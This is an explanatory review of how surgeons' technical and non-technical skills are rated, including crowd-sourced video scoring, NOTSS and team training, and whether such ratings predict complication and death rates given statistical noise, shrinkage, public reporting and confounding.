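Blood loss reflects what happens to the patient more directly than a rating does. In Ketel's eight oesophagus operations, it correlated −0.81 with specialists' total scores and −0.39 with the crowd's. The interval for the crowd runs from −0.88 to 0.52, so these data cannot show whether its scores are related to bleeding.

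Rabil, Jalfon and colleagues (2024), in *Association of Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills and Outcomes*, tested whether feedback improves outcomes, rather than whether scores predict them. Five urologists at Yale received C-SATS scores and comments from experts and colleagues on their prostate removals for a year. The odds of sepsis (odds ratio 0.07, confidence interval 0.01 to 1.00) and of fluid collecting in the pelvis (0.09, 0.01 to 0.99) were lower than in the year before, but both intervals barely exclude no change. The surgeons' GEARS scores did not improve, so if the feedback did help patients, it did so through a change the scores did not measure. The study had no control group and tested several outcomes, so chance or some other change at the hospital could also explain the improvement.

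### Commercial interests and the move to software

Three of Holst's team, Lee White, Timothy Kowalewski and Thomas Lendvay, became shareholders in the company C-SATS, though they collected their data before it existed. Lendvay and another co-founder, Bryan Comstock, also worked on both Michigan prostate studies. The less favourable results from Laverty, Ketel and Olsen came from teams without the founders, but those teams also gave crowds harder tasks, so the founders' interest may not explain the difference.

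The company applies a loose standard for what counts as support in its C-SATS research list. The list includes the Michigan bypass study, in which surgeons did all the rating. It also quotes a 2022 review, which found that C-SATS scores compare well with experts' scores but that research is still needed on whether using them improves patient outcomes.

Johnson & Johnson bought C-SATS in 2018, and by then the service no longer relied only on laypeople. UW CoMotion, the University of Washington's innovation office, described it as paying experts to analyse videos, and Johnson & Johnson mentioned "expert surgeons and trained reviewers". Laverty and colleagues describe the raters as trained medical staff who are not experts in surgery. C-SATS told them that agreement between its raters was above 0.9 but would not disclose the data.

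Software has not clearly replaced human raters. Laverty's team was still using C-SATS for a study published in September 2025, and few automated systems have worked outside the hospitals that built them. But interest has shifted toward software, and Laverty, Ketel and Olsen all look to artificial intelligence to do what crowds could not. C-SATS now offers customers a separate agreement that lets it use their videos to improve AI models, and in August 2026 Johnson & Johnson (2026) published a report promoting AI and connected data in surgery as "surgical intelligence".

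## Do teamwork and judgement predict outcomes as well as technical skill does?

In the studies described so far, peers, crowd workers and software mostly scored how a surgeon handles instruments and tissue. But a surgeon can also harm a patient by overlooking a scan result, persisting with a failing plan or ignoring a nurse's warning. Psychologists call the abilities that prevent such mistakes non-technical skills. These skills include situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what may happen next), decision making, communication, teamwork and leadership.

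### How observers score behaviour

The most widely used scale for surgeons is NOTSS (Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons), according to the review *The Utility of Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS) as an Assessment Tool*. Surgeons, psychologists and anaesthetists in Scotland developed it. It has four categories, each with three elements, and an observer scores each from 1 (poor) to 4 (good). A score of 1 means the surgeon endangered the patient or could have done so. The table gives sample behaviours from the University of Aberdeen's *The Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS) System Handbook v1.2*.

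| Category | Good behaviour | Poor behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Keeps track of blood loss | Needs someone to read out the patient's notes mid-operation, not having read them before |
| Decision making | Sees that the plan is not working and switches to another | Makes the same error repeatedly |
| Communication and teamwork | Stops when the anaesthetist or scrub nurse asks | Starts without checking that the equipment is ready |
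| Leadership | Stays calm and delegates tasks | Makes sarcastic comments to nurses |

Oxford NOTECHS is adapted from a scale for airline crews. Its four categories are similar to those of NOTSS, but NOTSS usually rates one surgeon. NOTECHS observers score the surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses separately, then add the scores to give a team total of up to 48.

Observers can score what people say more easily than what they think. Anton, Anderson-Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Development of simulation scenarios for surgeons’ non-technical skills evaluation*, note that NOTSS ratings are more reliable for communication and leadership than for decision making and situation awareness. The handbook advises against using NOTSS in formal pass-or-fail assessment until researchers have evaluated it more fully.

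### Ratings and patients' results

In *Surgical team behaviors and patient outcomes* (2009), Mazzocco and colleagues had observers record how often operating teams briefed each other and shared information, then searched the patients' charts for deaths and major complications within 30 days. Patients whose teams showed these behaviours less often had higher odds of death or a major complication (odds ratio 4.82, confidence interval 1.30 to 17.87). The interval is so wide that the true effect could be small or very large. The analysis adjusted only for the ASA score, an anaesthetist's grade of the patient's general health, and not for the difficulty of the operation.

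Abahuje and colleagues studied 45 individual surgeons at one large US teaching hospital for *A Prospective Study to Assess the Relationship Between Nontechnical Skills for Surgeons* (2024). An observer and a nurse rated each surgeon on NOTSS during three to five operations. Only 25 of the surgeons had patients in the Illinois registry that supplied the outcome data. For each extra NOTSS point, a surgeon's risk-adjusted complication rate was 5.1 points lower (2.0 to 8.1), and the rates of death and return to the operating room were each 1.1 points lower.

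With 25 surgeons, the result for complications corresponds to a correlation of about −0.6. In the Illinois colectomy study, which used the same collaborative's data, the correlation between technical skill and complications was −0.54. On these figures, the two kinds of rating predict complications about equally well, but both intervals are wide.

Behaviour in the operating room may not explain all of the NOTSS result. If the figures are percentage points, each additional NOTSS point would correspond to 11 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. Hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration recorded only about 15 deaths per 1,000 operations in the years before their team training, so the effect looks too large to come from behaviour alone. The estimate also depends considerably on the analysis, since an earlier poster by Abahuje gives a difference in complications of 3.9 instead of 5.1.

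The poster also separates complications that depend on the surgeon's skill from those that do not. The link with NOTSS was at least as strong for complications unrelated to skill (−4.5) as for skill-related ones (−4.1). Good judgement might prevent both kinds, for example through better planning. But the same pattern would appear if the low-scoring surgeons had sicker patients in ways the risk adjustment missed.

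Two smaller studies found no benefit. In one, *Do surgeon non-technical skills correlate with teamwork-related outcomes during robot-assisted surgery?*, Ahmed, Lone and colleagues scored the non-technical skills (NOTSS) of three surgeons in 20 robotic prostate removals. The scores were unrelated to operating time, blood loss or the complexity of the surgery, though a sample of 20 operations could reveal only a very strong relation.

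The other study followed one Dutch team through 40 heart operations on children. The review *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* reports that the team's NOTECHS teamwork scores averaged 3.19 when there were no complications, 3.44 when there were minor ones and 3.28 when there were major ones (P < 0.05). Better teamwork probably did not cause the complications. A difficult operation gives a team more occasions to help each other and also carries a higher risk of complications. Technical ratings tend to fall when an operation is difficult.

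In *Impact of surgical non-technical skills on clinical outcomes*, Norton, Janda and colleagues (2025) counted the results of 21 studies. Nine of the 11 observational studies linked better non-technical skills to better patient outcomes, but only 3 of the 10 studies of team training did. They conclude that the link is significant and note that the 12 positive studies covered 98.4% of the procedures, but that percentage mostly reflects the size of a few studies. The difference between the two designs is more informative, because links in observational studies can come from differences between patients, hospitals and raters that are unrelated to the skills.

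Cooper and colleagues (2019) counted the reports of unprofessional conduct that co-workers had filed about each surgeon in the 36 months before a patient's operation. Patients whose surgeons had one to three reports had an 18% higher risk of complications than patients whose surgeons had none, and the risk was nearly 32% higher with four or more reports, according to Snyder (2019), writing for Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Deaths, reoperations and readmissions did not differ.

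The co-workers made their reports before these operations took place, so the outcomes cannot have influenced what they reported. They might still have been more willing to report a surgeon whose earlier patients had done badly. The reports also cover rudeness and similar conduct, only a small part of what NOTSS assesses.

### Technical errors and operating-room recorders

Poor teamwork could harm patients by causing technical errors. In 26 keyhole gallbladder removals, observers scored the teams on Oxford NOTECHS while also counting technical errors, which ranged from zero to six per operation. Surgeons' situation awareness scores correlated at −0.72 with the number of errors (confidence interval about −0.46 to −0.87). This is one of the strongest results in the field, but the observers saw both the behaviour and the errors. An observer who has just seen a surgeon cut the wrong tissue will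 find it hard to score that surgeon's awareness highly.

Operating-room recorders let different people score different aspects of an operation. The OR Black Box combines video of the room and the operation with sound, the patient's vital signs and data from devices. Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency*, found 17 clinical studies of such recorders. All 17 used the OR Black Box, and its founder co-wrote 13 of them.

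The operating room recordings show about one distraction a minute on average. In 56 gastric bypasses, negative non-technical behaviour was associated with technical errors. Siegel and colleagues think the studies linking errors to non-technical skills were probably too small to establish how much the links matter.

*The effect of intraoperative distractions on severe technical events*, a study of 60 gastric bypasses at three Toronto hospitals, also included technical skill. The odds of a severe technical event, such as an injury caused by an error, were 0.65 times as high for each step up in the surgeon's technical skill (0.43 to 0.93) and 1.29 times as high for each step up in machine alarms (1.05 to 1.66). Alarms were still related to severe events during the most critical steps of the operation after adjustment for team factors. An alarm may distract the surgeon, but it may also go off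 because the patient is already in trouble. The skill result is partly circular, since the errors that cause severe events also lower a skill score.

Less evidence connects the recordings to patients' recovery. Siegel and colleagues describe one study of 4,581 operations in which patients did better when teams followed the surgical safety checklist more closely. They point out that linking recordings to outcomes can breach the anonymity that staff and patients were promised.

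Recording can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Bergström and colleagues compared 20 operations recorded on video alone with 21 recorded with video and sound. Irrelevant conversation took up 4.2% of the operating time without sound recording and 1.4% with it. Complications did not differ, though only a very large difference would be detectable in 41 operations.

### Team training and deaths

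The largest study of team training, *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010), analysed 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA). Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses could train together. They learned to challenge each other over safety risks and to hold a checklist-guided briefing before each operation and a debriefing afterwards. Coaches followed up by telephone for a year.

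Deaths fell by 18% at the 74 trained hospitals and by 7% at the 34 that had not yet trained. After risk adjustment, the rate fell from 17 to 14 deaths per 1,000 operations at the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 at the others. The larger drop at the trained hospitals might have happened without training if their starting rate was high partly by chance.

Neily and colleagues dealt with this by matching hospitals on their earlier death rates and other characteristics. After matching, the decline was about 50% greater at the trained hospitals (rate ratio 1.49, 1.10 to 2.07). The difference is less certain without matching. Dividing the trained hospitals' rate ratio (0.82) by the others' (0.93) gives 0.88, with an interval from about 0.75 to 1.04.

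Each additional three months of training was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, which supports the view that training reduced deaths. But the VHA did not assign training at random. Regional directors ranked their preferred dates by how ready their hospitals were, and readier hospitals may have been improving anyway. In *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011) found that complications also fell.

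Even if the programme saved lives, that would not show that NOTSS scores predict surgeons' results. The researchers did not score surgeons, and their outcome data were each hospital's yearly numbers of operations and deaths. Some of the benefit may also have had little to do with individual skill. Teams told Neily and colleagues that they had learned in briefings, for example, that a patient was taking blood thinners. Learning this protects the patients of good and bad communicators alike, so a hospital's death rate could fall even if NOTSS scores did not predict which of its surgeons had the best results.

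Training can also raise the scores without a detectable benefit to patients. In the meta-analysis *Non-technical skills training in the operating theatre*, teams gained 6.97 points (3.88 to 10.06) on NOTECHS II, a later version of the Oxford scale, but patient outcomes did not improve significantly. The analysis included only a few dissimilar studies, so a modest benefit remains possible. The protocol *StOP?* describes a larger trial in which researchers randomly assign groups to use structured communication during operations and compare patients' outcomes.

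### When one person gives both scores

Researchers who compare technical and non-technical ratings have to keep a rater's general impression from influencing both. If that impression accounts for 30% of the variance in each score, the two scores will correlate at 0.3 even if the skills are unrelated.

A similar problem arises when raters know how the operation went, and NOTSS partly builds that knowledge into the score. The NOTSS handbook's examples of poor decision making include choosing an unsuitable manoeuvre "that leads to complication". A rater who follows the handbook will mark the surgeon down because of the complication, so the score will correlate with complications during surgery almost by definition. Complications that appear days later are a fairer test of whether the score predicts outcomes.

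The largest direct comparison of NOTSS, which rates non-technical skills, and OSATS, which rates technical skill, covered 404 operations by 85 trainees. The review *Teamwork Assessment Tools in Modern Surgical Practice* gives correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 between the four NOTSS categories and OSATS, so the scales share 16% to 34% of their variance. Seniority could explain much of this overlap, because trainees improve at both kinds of skill as they gain experience.

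In *Identifying novel indicators of non-technical skills derived from operative video annotation* (Dick, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), twelve experts scored decision making and situation awareness in five-minute clips of 40 appendix removals, and a separate group scored the same clips on GOALS. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.29 (P = 0.07), with a confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.55.

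This correlation is lower than in the trainee study, possibly because shared raters inflated the earlier figures. Random disagreement between raters could also explain the difference, because it lowers correlations. Agreement among Dick's NOTSS raters ranged from −0.48 to 0.65 across the four groups of videos. If both sets of average scores had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.29 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.58.

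### Does either rating add to the other?

None of these studies put both ratings into one model of patients' complications, so none can show whether a NOTSS score improves on a technical score or the reverse. The literature on how the two kinds of skill affect each other is large but inconclusive. In *Training technical or non-technical skills*, Gamborg, Salling and colleagues (2024) reviewed 203 studies and noted that researchers often examine the two separately.

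How much a second rating could add depends on how strongly it correlates with the first. If each rating has a correlation of size r with complication rates, and the two have a correlation of c with each other, together they account for 2r² ÷ (1 + c) of the variation in complication rates between surgeons. If r is 0.5, close to the Illinois figures, one rating alone accounts for 25%. The two together account for 39% if c is 0.29, as in Dick's study, and 33% if c is 0.5, as in the study of trainees.

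Detecting the smaller gain with 80% probability would take about 70 surgeons, nearly three times as many as Abahuje had. Even then, the gain might not come from teamwork. A technical score from a single video is noisy, so a teamwork rating could improve the forecast just by adding information about the surgeon's general competence. Scoring several videos per surgeon would reduce this problem. The protocol *Novel Assessments of Technical and Nontechnical Cardiac Surgery Quality* describes a study designed to measure both kinds of skill in heart surgery.

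### What operative video leaves out

Video from inside the patient's body doesn't show the team and usually has no sound, so Dick's raters scored only two of the four NOTSS categories, the two on which observers agree least. They gave higher scores to surgeons who dropped tissue more often. Dick and colleagues suggest that raters learn more from how a surgeon recovers from a mistake than from an operation without one. If so, short clips of easy operations are poorly suited to assessing judgement.

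Surgeons exercise much of their judgement before or after the operation. *The role of teamwork and non-technical skills for improving emergency surgical outcomes* lists deciding whether to operate, weighing other treatments, discussing the choice with the patient and planning the care afterwards. Technical scores from operative video don't measure these decisions, so a surgeon could score highly on an operation the patient did not need. NOTSS doesn't measure them either, since it covers only the time when the surgeon is scrubbed and gloved.

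Care after the operation may have the largest effect on deaths. Researchers call a death after a treatable complication a failure to rescue. *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer* reviewed 52 studies, many of which described communication, teamwork and how quickly staff called for senior help. Two surgeons could have the same leak rate but different death rates because one team notices leaks sooner, which a video of the operation would not show.

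Patients' records cover all these stages, and *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* describes a way to search them for non-technical errors linked to deaths after surgery. The reviewer marks whether there was an error and, if so, its NOTSS category. But a reviewer who knows the patient died is more likely to see a decision as a mistake, so this method is better suited to learning from deaths than to predicting which surgeons' patients will die.

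## How reliable are surgeons' complication rates as a yardstick?

A surgeon's complication rate depends partly on chance. Suppose a surgeon does 66 operations, each with an 18% risk of a complication, about the average in the Illinois colectomy study. The most likely count is 12 complications, but anything from 6 to 18 (9% to 27%) would be unremarkable, even if the surgeon operated equally well throughout. Because of this variation, even a perfect skill score would predict these rates poorly.

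### Real differences and chance

The reliability of a complication rate depends on how much surgeons really differ and how much chance adds:

reliability = V ÷ (V + p(1 − p)/n)

V is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of surgeons' true complication rates, meaning the rates they would have over an unlimited number of similar patients. The variance from chance alone is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average complication rate and n is the number of operations per surgeon. It gets smaller as surgeons do more operations.

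If the average rate is 18% and surgeons' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, V is 0.03², or 0.0009. With 66 operations per surgeon, the chance term is 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 66, or about 0.0022. The reliability is then 0.0009 ÷ 0.0031, or about 0.29, so more than two-thirds of the variation in recorded rates would be due to chance.

Deaths are much rarer than complications, so death rates are less reliable. If 3% of patients die and surgeons' true rates vary in the same proportion, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, 66 operations give a reliability of only 0.05. The table extends both examples. Its correlation columns show the square root of the reliability, which is the strongest correlation one would expect between a skill score and surgeons' observed rates, even if the score measured their true rates perfectly.

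| Operations per surgeon | Complications: reliability | Complications: best expected correlation | Deaths: reliability | Deaths: best expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 66 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 164 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 383 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,164 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The Illinois surgeons averaged about 26 colectomies a year. At that pace, a surgeon's complication rate would take about 15 years to reach a reliability of 0.7, and the death rate would take 45 years to reach 0.5.

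These figures depend heavily on the assumed spread between surgeons. If true rates varied with a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 3, 66 operations would give a reliability of 0.53. Data from Michigan suggest that 3 points may be too low. Researchers there analysed 5,033 partial colectomies by 345 surgeons, with an average complication rate of 24.5%, and estimated that a surgeon needed 168 operations in three years to reach a reliability of 0.7. By the formula, that implies a spread of about 5 points. But only one of the 345 surgeons did more than 168, and noise accounted for about 86% of the variation in the surgeons' rates.

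### What noise does to a correlation

As with simulator scores, noise weakens the observed correlation, an effect called attenuation. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose skill truly correlates −0.6 with complication rates and the skill score has a reliability of 0.8. With the 66 operations in the example, complication rates have a reliability of 0.29, so the expected correlation is −0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.29), or about −0.29. A strong relation would look weak, and weaker still if the surgeons were similar in skill.

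The Michigan bypass surgeons averaged 517 patients each. Under the same assumptions, that gives a reliability of 0.76 and an expected correlation of −0.47, so noise would have weakened the correlation much less there.

The observed correlation in Illinois was −0.54. Under the example's assumptions, the expected correlation would be only about −0.48 even if skill and true complication rates were perfectly related. Counting all of the surgeons' operations, about 180 each, barely changes that figure, because complications after the other operations were rarer. Either the Illinois surgeons differed more than the example assumes, or chance made the observed correlation stronger than the true one.

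With only 17 surgeons, chance could have strongly affected the correlation of −0.54. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r is Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is now the number of surgeons. Here z is −0.604 and its standard error is 0.267. The 95% interval for z, 1.96 standard errors either way, is −1.128 to −0.080, which converts back to correlations of roughly −0.81 to −0.08.

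With 17 surgeons, a correlation must be at least about 0.48 in size to be statistically significant. If the expected correlation is −0.29, a study of this size will reach significance only about one time in five, when chance has exaggerated the result. Those significant results would average about −0.58, twice the expected correlation.

A study would need about 90 surgeons to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.29, three times as many as the largest of the Michigan video studies had. Because recorded complication rates are so noisy, a smaller study that finds no correlation is weak evidence that skill makes no difference. It can still show that a skill score does not usefully predict the recorded rate.

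### How many operations do surgeons and hospitals do?

Researchers studied this problem in hospitals before studying individual surgeons. Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) examined seven operations for which a US government agency had recommended death rates as a measure of hospital quality. They calculated how many cases a hospital would need to reliably detect a death rate twice the national average, then checked how many hospitals did that many in three years.

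| Operation | Cases needed | Hospitals with enough cases |
|---|---|---|
| Craniotomy (opening the skull) | 64 | 33% |
| Removal of the oesophagus | 77 | 1% |
| Removal of part of the pancreas | 86 | 2% |
| Heart surgery on children | 138 | 25% |
| Repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm | 195 | 8% |
| Coronary artery bypass | 219 | 90% |
| Hip replacement | 2,668 | Under 1% |

Of the operations studied, only heart bypass was both common and dangerous enough to show whether a hospital had twice the usual death rate. Hip replacement is common, but only 0.3% of patients died, so a hospital could have twice that rate for years without anyone being able to tell.

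Individual surgeons do fewer operations than hospitals, so the problem is worse for them. *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2013) summarises a study by Kate Walker and colleagues of four kinds of surgery in England. Over three years, about three-quarters of surgeons did enough hip fracture or heart operations for poor performance to be identified, compared with 17% for bowel cancer surgery and 9% for removal of the oesophagus or stomach. A typical bowel surgeon did around ten cancer operations a year and would have needed about ten times as many for even a 60% chance that a poor record would stand out.

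A surgeon who does ten bowel cancer operations a year and loses 6% of patients on average, twice the normal rate, will have no deaths in more than half of all years. A year without deaths can therefore lead to what Walker's group called "false complacency".

Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, repeated the exercise with the death rates that the UK published for surgeons between 2010 and 2014. The median colon cancer surgeon had done 55 operations in three years. If that surgeon's patients died at three times the national rate, the data would have about a 20% chance of showing it. A 90% chance would require more than 200 operations. Deaths after weight-loss surgery were so rare (0.07%) that even a whole career of operations would probably be too few to give a good chance of detecting a rate five times the average. Across about 3,300 surgeon records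 for six kinds of operation, all but one surgeon had acceptable results. Harrison and colleagues did not find this surprising, and concluded that a result in the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance.

Complication rates should be a more reliable yardstick than death rates because complications are more common. In *Profiling Individual Surgeon Performance Using Information from a High-Quality Clinical Registry* (2015), Hall, Huffman and colleagues used the American College of Surgeons' national registry to compare 197 surgeons who had done 39,976 operations, about 200 each. They could identify surgeons with unusually high or low rates of complications and of wound infections, but not of deaths. Some surgeons' rates were unreliable even in the models that did best overall.

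A larger analysis of the same registry in Illinois was more discouraging. It covered 2,724 surgeons, with a median of 17 recorded operations each over 30 months. The median surgeon's rate had a reliability below 0.1 for all seven outcomes. The researchers could single out 11 surgeons for their overall complication rates and one for reoperations. The low numbers are partly explained by the registry recording only a sample of some surgeons' operations, but the Illinois colectomy study took its outcomes from the same registry. The researchers suggested assessing technical skill as one alternative way to judge surgeons. That makes sense if outcomes are too noisy to use, but the same noise makes it hard to check whether the skill assessments are right.

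Combining surgeons' results by hospital makes the rates more reliable, though not for every outcome. According to *A comprehensive evaluation of statistical reliability in ACS NSQIP profiling models* (2015), 98% of hospitals in the registry reached a reliability of 0.4 for complications across all operations, but none did for deaths after pancreas removal. For wound infections after colon surgery, which affect about 3% of patients, *The impact of surgical volume on hospital ranking* estimates that a hospital with fewer than 200 operations has a more than 10% chance of being wrongly placed in the worst quartile, where US hospitals can lose money.

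### Shrinkage

Statisticians often respond to small numbers with shrinkage, as the Illinois researchers did. The adjusted rate is the recorded rate multiplied by its reliability, plus the average rate multiplied by one minus the reliability. *Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality* (Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer, 2010) gives the example of a hospital with two deaths in ten pancreas operations, a recorded death rate of 20% compared with an average of 5%. If the reliability is 0.15, the adjusted rate is 0.15 × 20% + 0.85 × 5%, or about 7.2%.

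Adjustment pulls a surgeon's rate more strongly towards the average when the surgeon has fewer cases. In the example with an 18% average and a 3-point spread, a surgeon with 20 complications in 66 operations has a recorded rate of 30% and an adjusted rate of about 21.5%. A surgeon with four complications in ten operations has a recorded rate of 40% and an adjusted rate of 19.3%. Ten operations give a reliability of only 0.06, so this adjusted rate mostly reflects other surgeons' results.

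Shrinking hospitals' death rates toward the average improves forecasts of later deaths. Dimick and colleagues ranked US hospitals on deaths in 2003 and 2004, then tracked deaths over the next two years. For pancreas operations, the fifth of hospitals with the lowest recorded death rates later lost 7.6% of patients. When they ranked hospitals on the adjusted rates, the best fifth lost 2.7%. The odds of death in the worst fifth were 1.42 times those in the best fifth under the unadjusted ranking and 4.08 times under the adjusted one.

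Most of the improvement came from removing lucky hospitals from the top group. Of the 428 hospitals that originally ranked best, 403 had recorded no deaths, and many were very small. The median hospital did three of these operations in two years. At an average death rate of 5%, a hospital with three patients has an 86% chance of recording no deaths. For heart bypass, where the average hospital had 267 cases, adjustment hardly changed the forecasts.

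Researchers studying surgical skill can misinterpret shrunken rates in two ways. They may forget how little of a low-volume surgeon's adjusted rate comes from that surgeon's own results. For example, the 26 colectomies done by the Illinois group of four could not have supported the rate reported for them. Researchers may also assume that low-volume surgeons are average. If surgeons who do few operations really have worse results, pulling their rates towards the overall average makes them look better than they are and hides some of the difference that a skill score should predict. Pulling each surgeon's rate towards the average for surgeons with similar volume would avoid this, but every low-volume surgeon's rate would then depend partly on volume.

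### Publishing surgeons' results

Despite these problems, the UK has published results for named surgeons, starting with heart surgery after an inquiry into high death rates among children who had heart operations in Bristol. According to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, the heart surgeons' professional society at first published only whether each surgeon met its standard of falling within the 99.99% confidence limits around the national average. The Guardian then obtained surgeons' death rates under freedom of information law and printed them.

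Limits that wide make false accusations rare, but nearly every surgeon falls within them. If the national death rate is 2%, a surgeon with twice that rate has less than a one-in-ten chance of falling outside the limits after 300 operations.

In June 2013, the National Health Service in England extended publication of performance data to surgeons in nine specialties. Supporters expected this to help patients choose, make surgeons more accountable and improve care. Critics expected surgeons to turn away high-risk patients or manipulate their data, for example by recording patients as sicker than they were. There was also doubt about whether patients would use the figures, and *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a case study of heart surgery, notes that patients do not generally use published performance data to make decisions.

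Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection*, tested the critics' predictions on 111,431 English patients with bowel cancer. The team, which included two researchers from the 2013 study that warned of false complacency, Kate Walker and Jan van der Meulen, found no sign that surgeons had become more cautious. The share of patients who had a major operation was 63.3% before surgeons' outcomes were published and 63.2% after, and the patients' average predicted risk of death stayed at 2.7%. Surgeons also did not reclassify planned operations as emergencies, which would have kept those operations out of the published figures.

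Deaths within 90 days of a planned operation fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, faster than the earlier downward trend (P = 0.03). Deaths after emergency operations, which the published figures left out, did not fall. Better care as a result of publication would explain this pattern, but so would anything else that improved only planned surgery at about the same time. Sicker patients may also have dropped out in ways the risk model missed. The share of patients whose cancer had spread to other organs fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, but hospitals had changed how they recorded this, and many more records lacked the information.

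Even if publishing complication rates did save lives, the rates could still be useless for telling one surgeon from another. Surgeons may prepare patients more carefully because they know their results are being recorded, even if the rates are noisy. Walker's group recommended publishing results for teams or hospitals when individual surgeons do too few operations, and using outcomes that happen fairly often.

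In 2015 the US news organisation ProPublica published complication rates for about 17,000 surgeons, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Its measure had problems besides small numbers. According to *Evaluation of the ProPublica surgeon scorecard "adjusted complication rate" measure specifications* (2016), the measure excluded 82% of cases. It also missed 84% of complications, because it did not count those that happened before the patient left hospital, which is when most occur. Hospitals' results on the measure correlated strongly with their readmission rates but only weakly with established measures of complications.

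Hospitals can also give surgeons their results privately. *Improving surgical outcomes through surgeon specific reporting* (2026) describes a programme in which surgeons discussed their own reports in specialty groups. The death rate fell by nearly three-quarters (P = 0.003), but the programme also changed which patients had surgery and brought in palliative care for those at high risk. Some of the fall may therefore come from not operating on people who were likely to die, which can be good care but isn't evidence that surgeons operated better.

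### Other yardsticks

A better yardstick would be an outcome that is common, depends heavily on the surgeon and matters to patients. Every alternative to complication and death rates lacks at least one of these qualities.

In the Dutch weight-loss surgery data, reoperation depended more on the surgeon than the other five outcomes that Bruinsma and colleagues examined did, with differences between surgeons making up 1.5% of the total variation. But reoperations are rare, which is probably why only one surgeon stood out for them in the Illinois registry analysis.

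Composite outcomes combine several events so that there are more to count. Bruinsma and colleagues used one called textbook outcome, which a patient achieves by going home on time with no complication or readmission within 30 days. Surgeons accounted for 0.5% of its variation and hospitals for 5.2%, so it mixes the surgeon's work with the hospital's discharge practices. It could still measure a surgeon more reliably than reoperation does, because patients miss a textbook outcome much more often than they have a reoperation. If, for illustration, 10% of patients missed a textbook outcome and 1.5% had a reoperation, then with the Dutch estimates a surgeon would need about 640 operations for a reliability of 0.5 on textbook outcome and about 1,300 on reoperation. Dutch surgeons with at least 50 operations did a median of 323 in four years.

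Specimen quality avoids some of the noise because a pathologist can grade every cancer specimen, whether or not anything went wrong. Counts and measurements carry more information per patient than yes-or-no events. If the number of lymph nodes removed varied between patients with a standard deviation of 8, and surgeons' true averages varied with a standard deviation of 2, only 16 operations would give a reliability of 0.5, a tenth of the number needed for complications in the earlier example. Quality programmes often lose this advantage by using a cut-off, such as at least 12 nodes for colon cancer, one of the measures tested in *Reliability of the American College of Surgeons Commission on Cancer's Quality of Care Measures* (2017). The count also depends on how carefully the pathologist searches for nodes, and it is only loosely related to survival in the video studies.

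Operating time and blood loss are available for every patient too. *Association of surgeon and hospital volume with short-term outcomes* reports that, among Swedish surgeons who did robotic prostate removals, the share of operations that were quick or had little bleeding varied widely between surgeons, while readmissions varied less. A skill score would therefore have more variation to predict if researchers compared it with operating time instead of readmissions. But operating time matters less to patients than outcomes such as whether their cancer comes back.

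Harrison and colleagues favour outcomes that patients notice, such as how well they can function and how satisfied they are, but knew of no comprehensive system that reported these for individual surgeons. They also suggest tracking each surgeon's results continuously. A chart that adds up the difference between expected and actual deaths after every operation can show a run of bad results early, but it also produces more false alarms for surgeons who are doing well.

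## Is it the surgeon's skill that makes the difference?

Noise in complication rates usually makes the link between ratings and outcomes look weaker than it is, but confounding can make it look stronger or create a link where skill has no effect. Highly rated surgeons tend to operate more often, and they may work in better hospitals, treat different patients or use different equipment. Any of these could explain why their patients have fewer complications.

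### Volume

The difference in volume was large in the main Michigan and Illinois studies. The bypass figures come from the Los Angeles Times, and the sleeve figures from Varban and colleagues.

| Operation rated | Operations per surgeon per year, bottom quartile | Top quartile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastric bypass, Michigan | 53 | 157 | 3 |
| Sleeve gastrectomy, Michigan | 73 | 224 | 3 |
| Colectomy, Illinois | 3 | 51 | 20 |

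Whether volume is a confounder depends on how it helps patients. If operating often makes surgeons more skilled, and that skill prevents complications, then volume is not a confounder and the rating correctly identifies the safer surgeons. But if a busy surgeon's patients do better because the ward nurses see many such patients and notice leaks early, the benefit of the nurses' work is wrongly attributed to the surgeon's skill. Skill can also increase volume, since good surgeons attract more referrals.

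Including both the skill rating and volume in one statistical model can give misleading estimates of their separate effects when the rating is noisy. Suppose skill correlates −0.6 with complication rates and 0.6 with volume, volume has no effect of its own, and the rating has a reliability of 0.6. On its own, a rating one standard deviation higher would go with complication rates 0.46 standard deviations lower. In a model with both, that figure would shrink to 0.38, and each standard deviation of volume would seem to lower complication rates by 0.18 standard deviations. Volume would seem to have an effect because it carries information about skill that the rating missed.

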